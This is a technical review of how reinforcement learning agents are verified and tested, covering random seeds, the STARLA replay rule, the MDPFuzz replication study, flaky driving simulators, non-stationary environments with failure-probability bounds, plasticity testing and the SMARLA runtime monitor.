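| Crazy Climber, ever collides | 8,192 | 40,960 | 146 s | 1,313 s |
| Avoidance, collides within 100 steps | 625 | 15,625 | 1.5 s | 1,325 s |

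The stochastic models had between 4 and 25 times as many states as the deterministic ones, and Avoidance took almost 900 times as long. In all four rows, the stochastic policy reached as many states as the environment had under any behaviour, so building only the reachable part of the model did not make it smaller. This is probably because a softmax output gives every action at least a small probability. Ignoring very unlikely actions would shrink the model, but the result would then have to account for what was left out.

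Both methods have other restrictions. Bacci and Parker's method requires a small set of discrete actions, a ReLU network and exact equations for a deterministic environment. Gross and Spieker's method allows stochastic environments but requires discrete states and actions and a complete model of the environment. The games in their paper use image observations but are simplified versions with at most 40,960 states.

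Neither method allows a policy with memory. An engineer could use Gross and Spieker's method to confirm that the coin-tossing agent in the corridor reaches its goal with probability 1. To check the faster agent that remembers its last move, the engineer would first have to add that memory to the model's states.

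## Random environments and repeatable tests

An agent with a deterministic policy can still behave differently from run to run if its environment is random. Suppose the motor of a Cart-Pole cart has a 1 percent chance of failing on each push. Over 200 steps, there is an 87 percent chance of at least one failure, and the timing of failures varies between runs. The same agent could therefore start from the same state in two runs and keep the pole balanced in only one of them.

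In the formula for the probability of an episode, this randomness appears in the transition probabilities P, while the randomness of a stochastic policy appears in π. A tester can usually identify the source from a log of the runs. If an agent without memory takes different actions after identical observations, the policy is stochastic. If the same state and action lead to different next states, the environment is random. A random environment is still stationary if its transition probabilities stay fixed. For example, they stay fixed if a motor fails on 1 percent of pushes every year, but not if the failure rate rises from 1 percent to 3 percent as the motor wears out.

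Testers can deal with a random environment in three ways, which give different meanings to the basic terms of testing:

| Treatment | Test case | Failure | What a repeat adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the random seed | A starting state and a seed | The one resulting episode breaks a requirement | Nothing, if the simulator is repeatable |
| Accept the randomness | A starting state or a planned episode | At least one run breaks a requirement | Another chance to see a failure |
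| Measure the probability | A starting state | The probability of breaking a requirement is above a limit | A tighter estimate |

### Fixing the seed

Betten and colleagues make the seed, which they call a key, part of each test case. Their aim is to build a set of tests that is hard for most agents in a given environment, so that engineers can reuse it whenever they train a new one. The method filters candidate tests from any other testing tool:

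1. Run several trained policies on the candidate, all from the same state and with the same key.
2. Reject the candidate if every policy fails, because it may be impossible. Otherwise, its difficulty is the share of policies that fail. If 12 of 15 fail, the difficulty is 0.8.
3. Place the candidate on a grid according to how much the policies' observations differ and how confident the policies are at the start. Keep only the hardest test in each cell, so that the final set is varied.

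The shared key makes the comparison in step 2 fair. Without it, one policy might pass only because no enemy happened to appear during its run.

Betten and colleagues selected tests with 15 policies and tried them on 20 others, counting a failure if the game ended within ten steps. With candidates from MDPFuzz, the new policies failed these tests about 5 to 17 percentage points more often than tests selected with a single policy, depending on the game. With candidates from a genetic algorithm, the difference was 6 to 23 points. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of policies, but each extra policy adds less difficulty than the one before. The check for impossible tests was most useful in Space Invaders, where only about 38 percent of the MDPFuzz tests that a single policy had failed could be passed by any of the 15 policies, compared with 63 to 89 percent in the other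 three games.

However, a pass with one key shows only that the test is possible with that sequence of random events. The same starting state might be hopeless with another key. The reverse can happen too, when the method rejects a state because all 15 policies had bad luck with the one key they shared. (In Breakout the key makes no difference, since the game has no randomness after the start.)

Fixing a seed can also remove more variation than a tester intends. In the Lunar Lander task, an agent lands a spacecraft on uneven ground that the simulator generates at random. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* fixed the seed to make episodes repeatable, so every test had the same landscape and only the initial push on the spacecraft varied. Across four million different pushes, the agent failed about 0.5 percent of the time. That result is thorough for one landscape, but an agent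 could do much worse on another.

### STARLA's replay rule

Zolfagharian and colleagues assume a random environment because real environments tend to be complex. Their test cases contain no seed. STARLA's search produces planned episodes, mostly by splicing old ones together, and STARLA must check at the end whether the agent behaves as planned.

STARLA puts the simulator in the planned starting state and lets the agent act. If the agent picks an action that differs from the plan, STARLA replaces the agent's observation with the state stored in the plan. If the agent then picks the planned action, the run continues. Otherwise, STARLA discards the episode.

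For example, suppose the cart is 0.9 units right of centre, where the agent would push left, but the plan puts the cart at 1.1 units, where the agent pushes right. STARLA gives the agent the observation for 1.1 units, so the agent pushes right and the cart moves right from 0.9.

Zolfagharian and colleagues give three reasons why this is acceptable: the environment is random, the stored states really occurred in the simulator, and the stored and actual states are very similar. As evidence of similarity, they report that the cosine distance between the two states was below 0.25 in 94 percent of the deviations on Cart-Pole and 99 percent on Mountain Car.

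Those percentages are shares of deviations that fell below a threshold, and that threshold is weak. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, so it ignores their overall scale. For example, a Cart-Pole state with position 0.2, velocity 0.1, pole angle 0.01 and angular velocity 0.1 has a cosine distance of zero from a state with every number ten times larger. In the first state the cart is near the centre, but in the second it is at 2.0 and moving quickly towards the border at 2.4. Crossing that border is the fault STARLA looks for.

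The Mountain Car figure is even less informative. In the standard task, position ranges from −1.2 to 0.6 and velocity only from −0.07 to 0.07, so position dominates the cosine distance. Any two states with the car to the left of −0.2 have a cosine distance below 0.25, even if one has the car at the bottom of the valley and the other has it at the left border, where it would count as a fault. If the study compared raw states, a figure of 99 percent was almost guaranteed.

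Randomness doesn't justify the replay rule either. In a random environment, the cart might have ended up at 1.1, and a test could reasonably continue from there. But STARLA leaves the cart at 0.9 and changes only the observation, which simulates a sensor error. Zolfagharian and colleagues do mention imperfect sensors, which are a better defence of the rule. However, a proper test of sensor errors would limit them to the size that a real sensor produces, and the rule has no such limit. It also introduces errors only when they might change the agent's action.

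The standard versions of Cart-Pole and Mountain Car have no randomness after the start, so a deterministic agent can produce only one episode from each starting state. If STARLA replayed a spliced plan without replacing any observations, it would reproduce the original episode from that starting state, regardless of how the plan continued after the splice.

In the Cart-Pole experiments, STARLA's 1,500 starting episodes contained about 494 failures, and each search also ran about 128 episodes with an altered state. Even if all 128 failed, the total would be 622, but STARLA reported an average of 2,367 failures from the search. If the study used the standard physics, at least 1,745 of these were repeats or depended on a false observation. Random testing, which STARLA beat by 32 percent in this comparison, gained no failures in these ways.

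A more convincing check would start the agent from the planned state several times, leave its observations alone, and report how often it fails.

### Estimating the probability of failure

A verifier can use a model of the environment's random outcomes to calculate probabilities directly, as the methods of Bacci and Parker and of Gross and Spieker do. If only a simulator is available, a tester has to estimate the probabilities from repeated runs.

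*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests agents that play Super Mario Bros. A search first finds a sequence of actions that completes a level and marks the points where a wrong move leads to certain death. Each test replays the actions up to one of these points, then lets the agent play for 40 steps. In a random environment, the same actions may lead to different states, so the dangerous situation the agent faces can vary between runs of the same test.

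The study ran every test ten times and reported the share of failures. On the simplest set of tests, the least safe agent failed about 38 percent of runs and the safest failed 10 percent. These figures are averages over many tests, and ten runs are too few to estimate the failure rate on any single test precisely. If an agent fails a test in three of ten runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for its failure rate is 7 to 65 percent. If it never fails, the true rate could still be as high as 26 percent.

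The search also has to repeat actions to avoid missing rare outcomes. The study gives a formula for the number of repeats, according to which 22 are enough to see every outcome with 90 percent confidence if the rarest has a probability of 0.1. This is correct for one particular outcome but not for seeing all of them. With ten equally likely outcomes, 22 repeats have only about a 30 percent chance of producing all ten, and 44 would be needed for 90 percent.

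A tester can draw a new seed at random for each run and record it. The share of runs that fail then estimates the failure probability, and anyone can replay a failure from its seed. The estimate is valid only if the tester draws the seeds without regard to the results, rather than searching for seeds that cause failures.

### The replication of MDPFuzz

Pang and colleagues present MDPFuzz as suitable for both deterministic and stochastic policies, but *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* describes it as a tool for deterministic ones. MDPFuzz's search does rely on repeatable episodes. It measures a starting state's sensitivity by how much the reward changes after a small alteration to that state. If chance alone can change the reward by 20 points, a state may look sensitive even when the alteration had no effect.

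Two of the four original test environments were random. One was Bipedal Walker, in which a two-legged robot crosses uneven ground. Pang and colleagues could have reset its seed before each run but didn't. The other was CARLA, where the replicators knew of no way to control all the randomness. For example, the simulator chooses at random which way other vehicles turn at an intersection. The replicators warn that this can make results unstable and prevent anyone from repeating a test, though they don't call it a bug.

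They did find several bugs and omissions in the published code:

- In the cooperative navigation game, the tool stored the final state of each episode instead of its starting state. Later tests therefore began where an earlier episode had ended, and many were probably very short.
- In the same game, the sensitivity measurement never used the altered state.
- In Bipedal Walker, about 20 percent of the alterations changed nothing.
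- The version without coverage guidance, which Pang and colleagues had used for comparison, existed only for Bipedal Walker. Even there, it still spent time calculating coverage that it didn't use.

After the replicators fixed the navigation game, the tool ran fewer than half as many tests in the same time. The 531,000 starting states that Pang and colleagues reported for this game therefore probably greatly overstate how much the tool had searched. The replicators could match the original results for the game only with the faulty code, which suggests that the original evaluation had the same bugs.

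The replicators then compared MDPFuzz with the unguided version twice. First, they ran the repaired original code on the four original environments for a fixed time. The unguided version found more faults in three of them, and MDPFuzz did better in CARLA.

For the second comparison, the replicators rewrote both versions from the published description and added three environments: Cart-Pole, Lunar Lander and a taxi game. They gave each method 5,000 tests per environment and repeated the experiment five times (three for CARLA). The unguided version found at least as many faults as MDPFuzz in all seven environments. It found 175 percent more on the aircraft collision-avoidance network, its largest lead, and 33 percent more in CARLA. Both versions beat random testing in every environment except Lunar Lander, where all three methods did equally well.

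In every environment except CARLA, MDPFuzz spent more time calculating coverage than running the agent. The replicators tried 20 combinations of its settings and found none that was clearly best.

The evidence against coverage guidance is strong for six of the environments. It is less certain for CARLA, because the two comparisons disagreed. They used different code and budgets, but chance may also explain part of the disagreement, since each comparison had only three repeats and nobody fully controlled the simulator's randomness.

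### Flaky driving simulators

A test is flaky if it passes on some runs and fails on others when nothing has changed. Some widely used simulators give different results even when testers fix every seed they can, even though, as *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) explains, fixed seeds and deterministic physics should in theory make a simulator repeatable.

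*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) ran each test ten times in five setups built from two simulators and four driving systems. It fixed the seeds for traffic and traffic lights where the simulator allowed it. *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin) also ran each test ten times. The first five rows of the table come from the first paper and give the rate for the safety or driving requirement with the most flaky tests. The last two rows come from the second, which counted a test as flaky if the number of violations of any requirement differed between runs.

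| Simulator | Driving system | Tests | Flaky tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Built-in | 1,000 | 16% |
| CARLA | Pylot, made of several modules | 1,000 | 6% |
| CARLA | Transfuser, a single network | 100 | 40% |
| BeamNG, town with traffic | Built-in | 1,000 | 74% |
| BeamNG, empty single-lane road | Built-in | 1,000 | 1% |
| CARLA | TransFuser++, a single network | 220 | 44% |
| MetaDrive | Small network trained by reinforcement learning | 1,000 | 0.3% |

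Only the MetaDrive system is clearly a reinforcement learning agent, and its results were almost perfectly repeatable. But MetaDrive is also a much simpler simulator than CARLA, so this doesn't show that such agents are immune to flaky tests. The two BeamNG rows used the same simulator and driving system, so the difference between them shows how much the scene matters. Ten runs also miss some flaky tests. A test that fails 5 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of passing all ten runs.

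Osikowicz and colleagues traced where repeated runs first diverged. In CARLA, all 220 scenarios diverged, 217 of them within the first three observations, so the main cause was probably how the simulator sets up a scene. Small differences then grew. In one scenario, a neighbouring car sometimes pulled ahead before cutting in and sometimes stayed behind, which led to six different outcomes in ten runs.

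They also report that the average similarity between two CARLA runs fell below 10 percent after 12 seconds. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because their measure multiplies together the similarities of every observation and action so far. At 20 steps per second, that makes 480 similarities, and an average of 99.5 percent for each would bring the product down to 9 percent. The flaky outcomes are much better evidence of a problem.

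Possible causes of differences between repeated runs include parallel tasks that finish in a different order, rounding errors, and code that depends on the computer's clock. Many simulators are built on game engines, which are designed to put fast graphics ahead of repeatability. The agent can also contribute. In nine MetaDrive scenarios, the runs first differed in the agent's action, after identical observations.

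Researchers often discard flaky tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) discarded the 1 to 5 percent of its tests that were flaky. But a test may be flaky because the car only narrowly avoids a crash, and testers should keep such cases. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found physically impossible events in only one, where a street disappeared under the car. In 28 others, all the runs looked like normal driving with small differences, and in the remaining 11 a vehicle became unstable.

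According to *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), there are very few published remedies for tests that give inconsistent results, apart from discarding them. The paper suggests running each test in two simulators and trusting results more when they agree. This should filter out many artifacts of a single simulator, but it could also filter out real failures that only one of the two models well.

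### What a fixed budget buys

Repeating tests is a poor way to find as many failures as possible. Amini and colleagues ran 1,000 random tests of Pylot once each and found 19 with a collision. With ten runs per test, they found 66. They could have expected about 190 if they had used those 10,000 simulations to run 10,000 different tests. At 5.6 minutes per simulation, either choice would take 39 days on one machine.

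The 190 failures would be harder to use, though. If a car crashes in 2 percent of runs from some starting state, an engineer needs 50 more runs on average to reproduce the crash. After a repair, the engineer needs 149 runs without a crash, or about 14 hours, to be 95 percent confident that the crash rate is below 2 percent.

Amini and colleagues reduced the number of repeats by training a classifier to predict which tests are flaky and repeating only those. For Pylot, this cut the number of simulations from 10,000 to 3,631. The worst cases found by this method were more severe than those from single runs, but less severe than those from running every test ten times.

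In a repeatable simulator, testers can reproduce a crash on the first attempt by reusing its stored seed. But a test with a fixed seed covers only one sequence of random events. If a starting state leads to a crash with 2 percent of seeds, a test with one randomly chosen seed will miss the crash 98 percent of the time, and rerunning the test with the same seed will never reveal it.

Replaying a stored seed may also fail to show whether a repair worked. Suppose a gust at step 90 knocked the pole over because the pole was already leaning. The retrained agent moves differently, so the same gust may arrive when the pole is upright. The agent then passes, although it may be no better at handling gusts. The engineer has to test it with new seeds to find out.

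## Stationary and changing environments

An environment is stationary if its transition probabilities P(s, a, s′) and rewards R(s, a) stay the same over time, and non-stationary if either changes. Repeated runs and new seeds help a tester only if later runs follow the same rules as earlier ones, as they do in a stationary environment.

*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) uses a slightly looser definition of stationarity that compares whole episodes. The rules may differ between step 3 and step 180, as long as each step follows the same rules in every episode. A traffic light that turns red at step 60 of every run would satisfy this definition but not the usual one. The difference matters little in practice, because a tester can add a step counter to the state.

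The simplest model of a changing environment is piecewise stationary. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments*, write it roughly like this, with a matching definition for rewards:

- P = P₀ until time T₀
- P = P₁ after T₀, until T₁
- P = P₂ after T₁, until T₂, and so on

Each T is a change-point. Between two change-points the environment is stationary, so the methods in the earlier sections work there, but a result obtained under P₀ may be false under P₁. Some environments drift gradually, which this model can approximate with many small jumps. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) also distinguishes one-way changes, such as wear, from recurring ones, such as ice that returns every winter. Other learning agents can change an environment too, as the section on multi-agent systems explains.

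*NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents whatever changes in an environment, such as gravity or friction, as a parameter θ. The transition probabilities become P(s′ | s, a, θ), and θ changes according to a rule θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, t). Whether an environment is stationary depends on what the tester counts as its state. If the state includes θ and f doesn't depend on t, the combined system is stationary. Adding the time t to the state would make every environment stationary, but then no state would ever occur twice, and a test at one time would be no evidence about later times.

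### Wind, brakes and a hidden load

A drone flying through gusts that always come from the same probability distribution is in a random but stationary environment, like the cart whose motor fails on 1 percent of pushes every year. An estimate of the drone's failure rate from repeated flights therefore remains valid.

A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop if its brakes are new and slow it by 8 metres per second every second. A few years later, the worn brakes slow it by only 6 metres per second every second, and it needs about 33 metres. If the policy brakes fully when an obstacle is 30 metres away, the car stops in time with new brakes but hits the obstacle with worn ones. The state (position and speed) and the action are the same in both cases, but the next state is different, so the environment is non-stationary.

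The third case is a delivery robot that can't observe the weight of its load, which differs on each trip but always comes from the same distribution. The same push moves the robot less when the load is heavy, so the rules can appear to change between trips. If the state includes the weight, the rules are fixed, and the robot has a partial view of a stationary environment. Keplinger and colleagues call environments of this kind contextual Markov decision processes and classify them as non-stationary environments that change only between episodes. Both descriptions are correct, because only the first includes the weight in the state.

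If customers start ordering heavier goods, the transition probabilities stay the same and only the mix of starting conditions changes. A result for one particular load still holds, but a failure rate averaged over the old mix of loads no longer applies.

The tester can treat the brakes the same way, by adding the thickness of the brake pads to the state. The pads barely wear during one short episode, so the tester has to set their thickness in the environment configuration and test at several values. Ten values require ten times as many tests. This method works only for changes that somebody has anticipated.

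A mismatch between simulator and world is different again. If the simulated car slows by 8 and the real one slows by 6 from the day it leaves the factory, both environments are stationary, but the test results describe the wrong one. Logs can help to tell the four cases apart:

| Cause | Early and late runs in the world | Simulator compared with world | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Same distribution | Same distribution | More runs |
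| Partial observation | Same distribution over many trips | Same, if the simulator draws the hidden value correctly | Set the hidden value in the configuration |
| Mismatch | Same distribution | Different from the first day | Correct the simulator |
| Change | Different distributions | Alike at first, then different | Retest, or test over a range |

Some changes are easy to detect. If a Cart-Pole motor starts failing on 3 percent of pushes instead of 1 percent, a log of about 500 pushes will usually show the change. But the log has to include the situations that changed. For example, a log from a car that rarely brakes hard provides little evidence about hard braking.

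DARLING, the method of Gerogiannis and colleagues, deals with this by scheduling probing episodes in which the agent acts at random. If the change could be anywhere, it has to monitor every combination of state, action and step. Cart-Pole has 4 million of these combinations when each of its four state variables is divided into ten intervals. Random actions are also unacceptable for a car on a public road. An earlier method, MASTER, checks whether the agent is doing worse than theory predicts. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that its detector can't trigger until at least 1.4 × 10¹⁹ episodes have passed, which would take about 450 million years at a thousand episodes per second.

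### The case for assuming that nothing changes

The papers on the four testing methods in the first section don't defend the stationarity assumption, since they don't list it. A defence for safety-critical use would need something like these premises:

1. The simulator matches the real environment.
2. Limits on the operating conditions keep the environment close to the one that engineers tested.
3. The environment changes slowly enough for engineers to retest the agent before the old results expire.

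Even if the first premise is true on the day of the test, it can become false later. For example, a simulator that perfectly matches a new car will match it poorly once the car is old. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) point out in *SMARLA* that agents often train in simulators and then work in environments whose dynamics change over time, where the policy may no longer be safe. Marzari and colleagues observe that most verification methods also assume known or accurately approximated dynamics, while real systems face model errors, disturbances and non-stationarity.

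The second premise wrongly equates limits on conditions with limits on rules. A car can stay below 50 kilometres per hour, in dry weather, on approved roads, while wear reduces its braking power from 8 to 6. Engineers could also set limits on physical quantities such as braking power, but then they would need to test the agent throughout the permitted range. NS-Gym, the simulation toolkit of Keplinger and colleagues, has six adjustable settings for Cart-Pole alone. Ten values for each setting give a million environments, and the STARLA budget of 6,941 episodes would cover fewer than 1 percent of them, even at one episode each.

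The third premise is plausible for brake pads but not for a burst brake hose or an overnight update to a sensor's software. It also depends on someone noticing the change. If the crash rate doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 percent of episodes, an engineer who counts crashes needs roughly 12,000 episodes, about 24 of them ending in a crash, to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the increase. Retesting can also be slow. The complete proof for the emergency-braking system described earlier took 1,043 hours (about 43 days) on one graphics processor, so it could not be repeated every month on the same machine.

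### How a guarantee weakens

A guarantee can still be useful after the environment changes, but it weakens by an amount that depends on the size of the change and the length of the episode.

Total variation distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, which equals the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If a motor's failure rate rises from 1 to 3 percent, the distance between the old and new distributions of the next state is 0.02.

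Suppose this distance is at most e for every state and action. The effect over H steps follows from an imaginary experiment:

1. Run the old and new environments side by side with the same policy, from the same starting state. While both are in the same state, the agent can take the same action in both.
2. The two distributions of the next state overlap by at least 1 − e. It is therefore possible to pair the random outcomes so that both environments move to the same next state with at least this probability.
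3. The probability that they stay together for all H steps is at least (1 − e)ᴴ.
4. If they stay together throughout, either both runs fail or neither does. The new environment can add failures only in runs where the two have separated.

This gives

Pr(failure, new) ≤ Pr(failure, old) + 1 − (1 − e)ᴴ

Lobel and Parr (2024) prove in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that the overlap shrinks by at most this factor at every step. They use this result to bound the error in predicted reward, and a short extension covers failures. Earlier proofs added up the errors instead of tracking the overlap, so their bound on the difference between the two environments grows without limit as the number of steps increases.

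With e = 0.001, H = 200 and a verified failure probability of 0.1 percent, the new bound is 0.001 + 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. The table shows how the same 0.1 percent guarantee weakens in other cases.

| Largest change per step, e | 20 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.3% | 2.1% | 9.6% |
| 0.001 | 2.1% | 18.2% | 63.3% |
| 0.01 | 18.3% | 86.7% | Nearly 100% |

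These figures also make "slow enough to retest" measurable. If the environment drifts by 0.0001 per month, the engineer would have to verify the agent again every two weeks, because the 200-step bound stays below 1 percent only while the total drift since the last verification is below about 0.000045.

Lobel and Parr prove that their bound is tight, meaning it can't be improved without more information about the change. Their example has two states, one good and one bad. In the old environment, an agent that starts in the good state always stays there. In the new one, it moves to the bad state with probability e at each step and can never return. If the bad state counts as a failure, the probability of failure over H steps rises from zero to exactly 1 − (1 − e)ᴴ.

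Most changes are much less harmful than this. The worn motor, at a distance of 0.02, has a bound of about 98 percent over 200 steps, but a Cart-Pole agent that recovers easily from a missed push might hardly fail more often than before. The bound must allow for the possibility that every difference between the environments leads to a failure. It also uses the largest change in any state, even if the agent almost never visits that state. For predicted reward, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) gives a version that weights the change in each state by how often the policy visits it.

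### When the dynamics are deterministic

The total-variation bound is useless for deterministic environments. Each action has only one possible result, so each distribution puts all its probability on a single next state. The distance between two such distributions is 0 if the states are identical and 1 if they differ at all. If a slight increase in gravity changes the pole's next angular velocity from 0.5000 to 0.5001, the distance is 1 and the bound on the failure probability is 100 percent.

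Noise makes the bound more useful. If random gusts move a drone at each step by an amount that follows a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and wear shifts the average position by 1 millimetre, the distance between the original and shifted distributions is only about 0.004. The bound still allows the failure probability to rise by up to 55 percentage points over 200 steps.

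For deterministic systems, it makes more sense to measure the change in metres than in probability. Suppose wear shifts the next position by at most δ, and one step of agent and environment together enlarges an existing gap by at most a factor L. After H steps, the gap between the old and new paths is at most

δ × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹)

With δ = 1 millimetre and 200 steps, the gap is at most 20 centimetres if L = 1. If L = 0.95, it is at most 2 centimetres, because the controller keeps correcting the error. If L = 1.05, it is at most 346 metres. An agent with discrete actions may have no useful L, since two almost identical states can make it push in opposite directions.

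### Verifying a whole set of environments

A verifier can avoid comparing an old environment with a new one by proving the property for every environment in a set. In the braking example, the set might cover every deceleration from 6 to 8 metres per second squared. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that starts full braking 35 metres from an obstacle will stop within 33.3 metres at any of these decelerations, so it is safe throughout the set. The proof uses no probabilities, so it works even though the dynamics are deterministic.

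The verifier has to specify whether the unknown value can change during an episode. If the value is constant, the proof covers a car with brakes of unknown quality, but not one whose brakes weaken halfway through a stop. If the value can change freely within the range at every step, the proof covers both slow drift and sudden jumps, but it is more pessimistic because it includes sequences that no real brakes would produce.

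A range has a practical advantage over e because people can check it. A mechanic can measure brake pads and replace them before the deceleration drops below 6. Nobody can measure the total variation distance in every state of a real road. If a proof fails at 6 but succeeds at 7, the engineer can make 7 the maintenance limit.

For random environments, the equivalent is a range of probabilities. Bacci uses such ranges to verify stochastic policies, with the method described earlier. The same kind of calculation could cover a motor whose failure rate is anywhere between 1 and 3 percent.

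The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. When Bacci listed every state of a Cart-Pole model separately to three decimal places, going beyond six steps took more than five hours, which is why the method groups states. Each uncertain setting adds another dimension to divide into cells. The proof for the taxiing aircraft used 16,384 cells, and dividing two uncertain settings, such as tyre grip and steering response, into ten intervals each would raise this to about 1.6 million. A verifier can use one wide interval instead of ten narrow ones, but its bounds then become looser and may be too loose to prove anything.

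According to Marzari and colleagues, it is an open question whether a guarantee should apply to the policy alone, to the policy in one environment, or to the policy across a set of environments. It is also unclear how to obtain a guarantee for a set of environments with a reasonable amount of computation.

### Testing how well an agent adapts

Some agents keep learning after release, which gives testers another question to ask about a change: whether the agent can adapt to it. Biagiola and Tonella (2022), in *Testing the Plasticity of Reinforcement Learning Based Systems*, call this ability plasticity. (*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the word differently, for the share of a network's initial error on a task that a fixed amount of training can remove.)

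Their tool, AlphaTest, looks for the boundary between changes that an agent can adapt to and changes that it can't. They explain it with a version of Cart-Pole that lasts up to 500 steps, in which an average reward of 475 counts as solving the task:

1. Make one setting at a time harder, by repeated doubling, until the trained agent's average reward falls below 380. The agent doesn't learn during this step, which only finds suitable step sizes.
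2. Combine the values. With five masses for the cart and four for the pole, there are 19 new environments besides the original.
3. Let the agent continue training in a new environment, several times with different seeds. It has adapted if more than half of these attempts reach an average of 380.
4. Put each adapted agent back in the original environment. If its average there is below 450, it has regressed, meaning that it has partly forgotten the original task.
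5. Search between a success and a failure until the two environments differ by no more than about 5 percent.
6. Estimate the untried combinations from their neighbours, and count how many the agent can handle.

Training takes a lot of computation, so AlphaTest also uses a shortcut. If the agent can't adapt to one environment, the tool assumes the agent can't adapt to any environment that is at least as hard in every parameter. This greatly reduces training, but the assumption could be wrong if two changes partly cancel out. For example, a heavier cart might need stronger pushes, while a heavier pole might make those pushes less risky.

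The default pass mark measures performance rather than safety. An agent could drop the pole almost immediately in 24 percent of episodes, balance it for the full 500 steps in the rest, and still average 380. Biagiola and Tonella let users substitute a safety condition, but the pass mark applies only after the agent has adapted, so it doesn't count crashes that happen while a car is learning to use its worn brakes.

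Plasticity testing also partly relies on stationarity. Each new environment stays fixed while the agent trains in it, so the test covers a single change followed by a stable period. An agent might pass this test and still fail to adapt to ongoing change, such as brakes that keep wearing.

### Performance after a change

NS-Gym makes standard simulated tasks change over time. For each parameter, the user chooses a schedule for when it changes and a rule for how it changes. For example, the pole in Cart-Pole can gain mass at every step while gravity increases or decreases at random every three steps. The user also decides whether the agent is told that something has changed, is told the size of the change, or receives an updated model of the environment. Agents train or plan in a stationary version and then act in the changing one, with no information about future changes.

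In one task, Frozen Lake, an agent must cross a slippery grid without falling into holes. In the standard version, it earns 1 point for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, so its average reward equals its success rate. Keplinger and colleagues changed the probability that the agent moves in its intended direction, without telling the agent. The table compares a deep Q-learning agent with a planner that prepares for the worst case.

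| Probability of moving as intended | Deep Q-learning | Worst-case planner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.60 |

Some of the decline was unavoidable, because slippery ice makes the task harder for any agent. But the planner still succeeded 60 percent of the time in the worst condition, so most of the deep Q-learning agent's failures there were probably avoidable. The deep Q-learning agent's standard errors are large, between 0.12 and 0.19, so its exact figures are uncertain.

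The results also show how loose the total-variation bound can be. Going from 0.8 to 0.6 is a change of up to 0.2 per step, for which the bound allows the failure probability to rise by as much as 89 percentage points over ten moves. The measured increase for the deep Q-learning agent was 25 points.

A warning that the environment has changed helps an agent only if the agent can use it. When the Cart-Pole settings kept changing, an updated model raised the average reward of an ordinary tree-search planner from 149 to 703, because the planner could plan with the new physics. The deep Q-learning agent's average reward rose only from 96 to 101. Its policy was already fixed, and Keplinger and colleagues say such an agent has difficulty adapting in a limited time.

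Continued learning reduces the damage but doesn't always prevent it. Duan and colleagues trained agents to make a simulated two-legged robot run, and changed the friction and joint damping halfway through training. They set a standard change that agents could still adapt to with ordinary training, then tested changes half and double that size. The agents replayed past experiences as they learned, and the methods differed in which experiences they replayed most often. With a widely used method that replays surprising experiences more often, the average reward over the 100,000 steps after the halfway point was 11,835 without a change, 10,267 with the half-size change and 5,204 with the double-size one. With their own method, which gives less weight to experiences that the change has made obsolete, the averages were 11,895, 11,790 and 9,856.

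These are average rewards, which can fall sharply without any accidents, for example if a robot runs more slowly. Both sets of experiments were done entirely in simulation, so they show that modest changes can greatly reduce a trained policy's reward, but not how often changes of this size happen in real use.

Agents can also adapt without changing their parameters by reading a record of their recent experience. Run and Ding warn that this record can become misleading after a change, because it contains evidence about rules that no longer apply. This is another reason not to test agents only with an empty memory. Run and Ding recommend measuring how quickly an agent recovers after a change and how it reacts to outdated information, because a good average score doesn't show either one.

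### SMARLA, a monitor for running agents

If testing can't anticipate every change, a monitor might catch the failures as they develop. SMARLA is the monitor mentioned earlier that reuses STARLA's grouping rule. Like STARLA, it requires discrete actions and a deterministic policy. It works as follows:

1. Run the trained agent from random starts and label each episode as safe or unsafe. For Cart-Pole, there were 2,200 episodes, of which 215 were unsafe.
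2. Group the states and train a random forest to predict unsafe episodes, as in STARLA.
3. During operation, update the prediction at every step. Raise an alarm when the upper end of its 95 percent confidence interval exceeds a 50 percent probability of a violation.

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested it on three tasks, using 1,000 new episodes of each. In the third task, the agent drives on a three-lane highway for up to 30 steps and must avoid other vehicles.

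| Task | Violations predicted | False alarms among safe episodes | Average steps from alarm to violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 99 of 99 | 1% | 104 |
| Mountain Car | 132 of 132 | 0.2% | 74 |
| Highway driving | 40 of 59 | 4.8% | 3 |

The first two results are excellent, although a monitor that misses 3 percent of violations could still succeed 99 times out of 99. The highway task is closest to a safety-critical use. On that task, the monitor missed a third of the collisions and raised 46 false alarms, more than its 40 correct predictions. In some episodes, it gave only one step of warning.

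False alarms would also be a bigger problem with a better agent. About 10 percent of the Cart-Pole test episodes were unsafe. If only 0.1 percent were, and the monitor still raised false alarms in 1 percent of safe episodes, about 91 percent of its alarms would be false.

Zolfagharian and colleagues give changing environments as one reason to monitor agents, but their monitor, SMARLA, relies on a stationary environment. The transition probabilities in its formal model have no time index, and its predictions depend on the stated hypothesis that patterns of action values from unsafe training episodes will reappear in operation.

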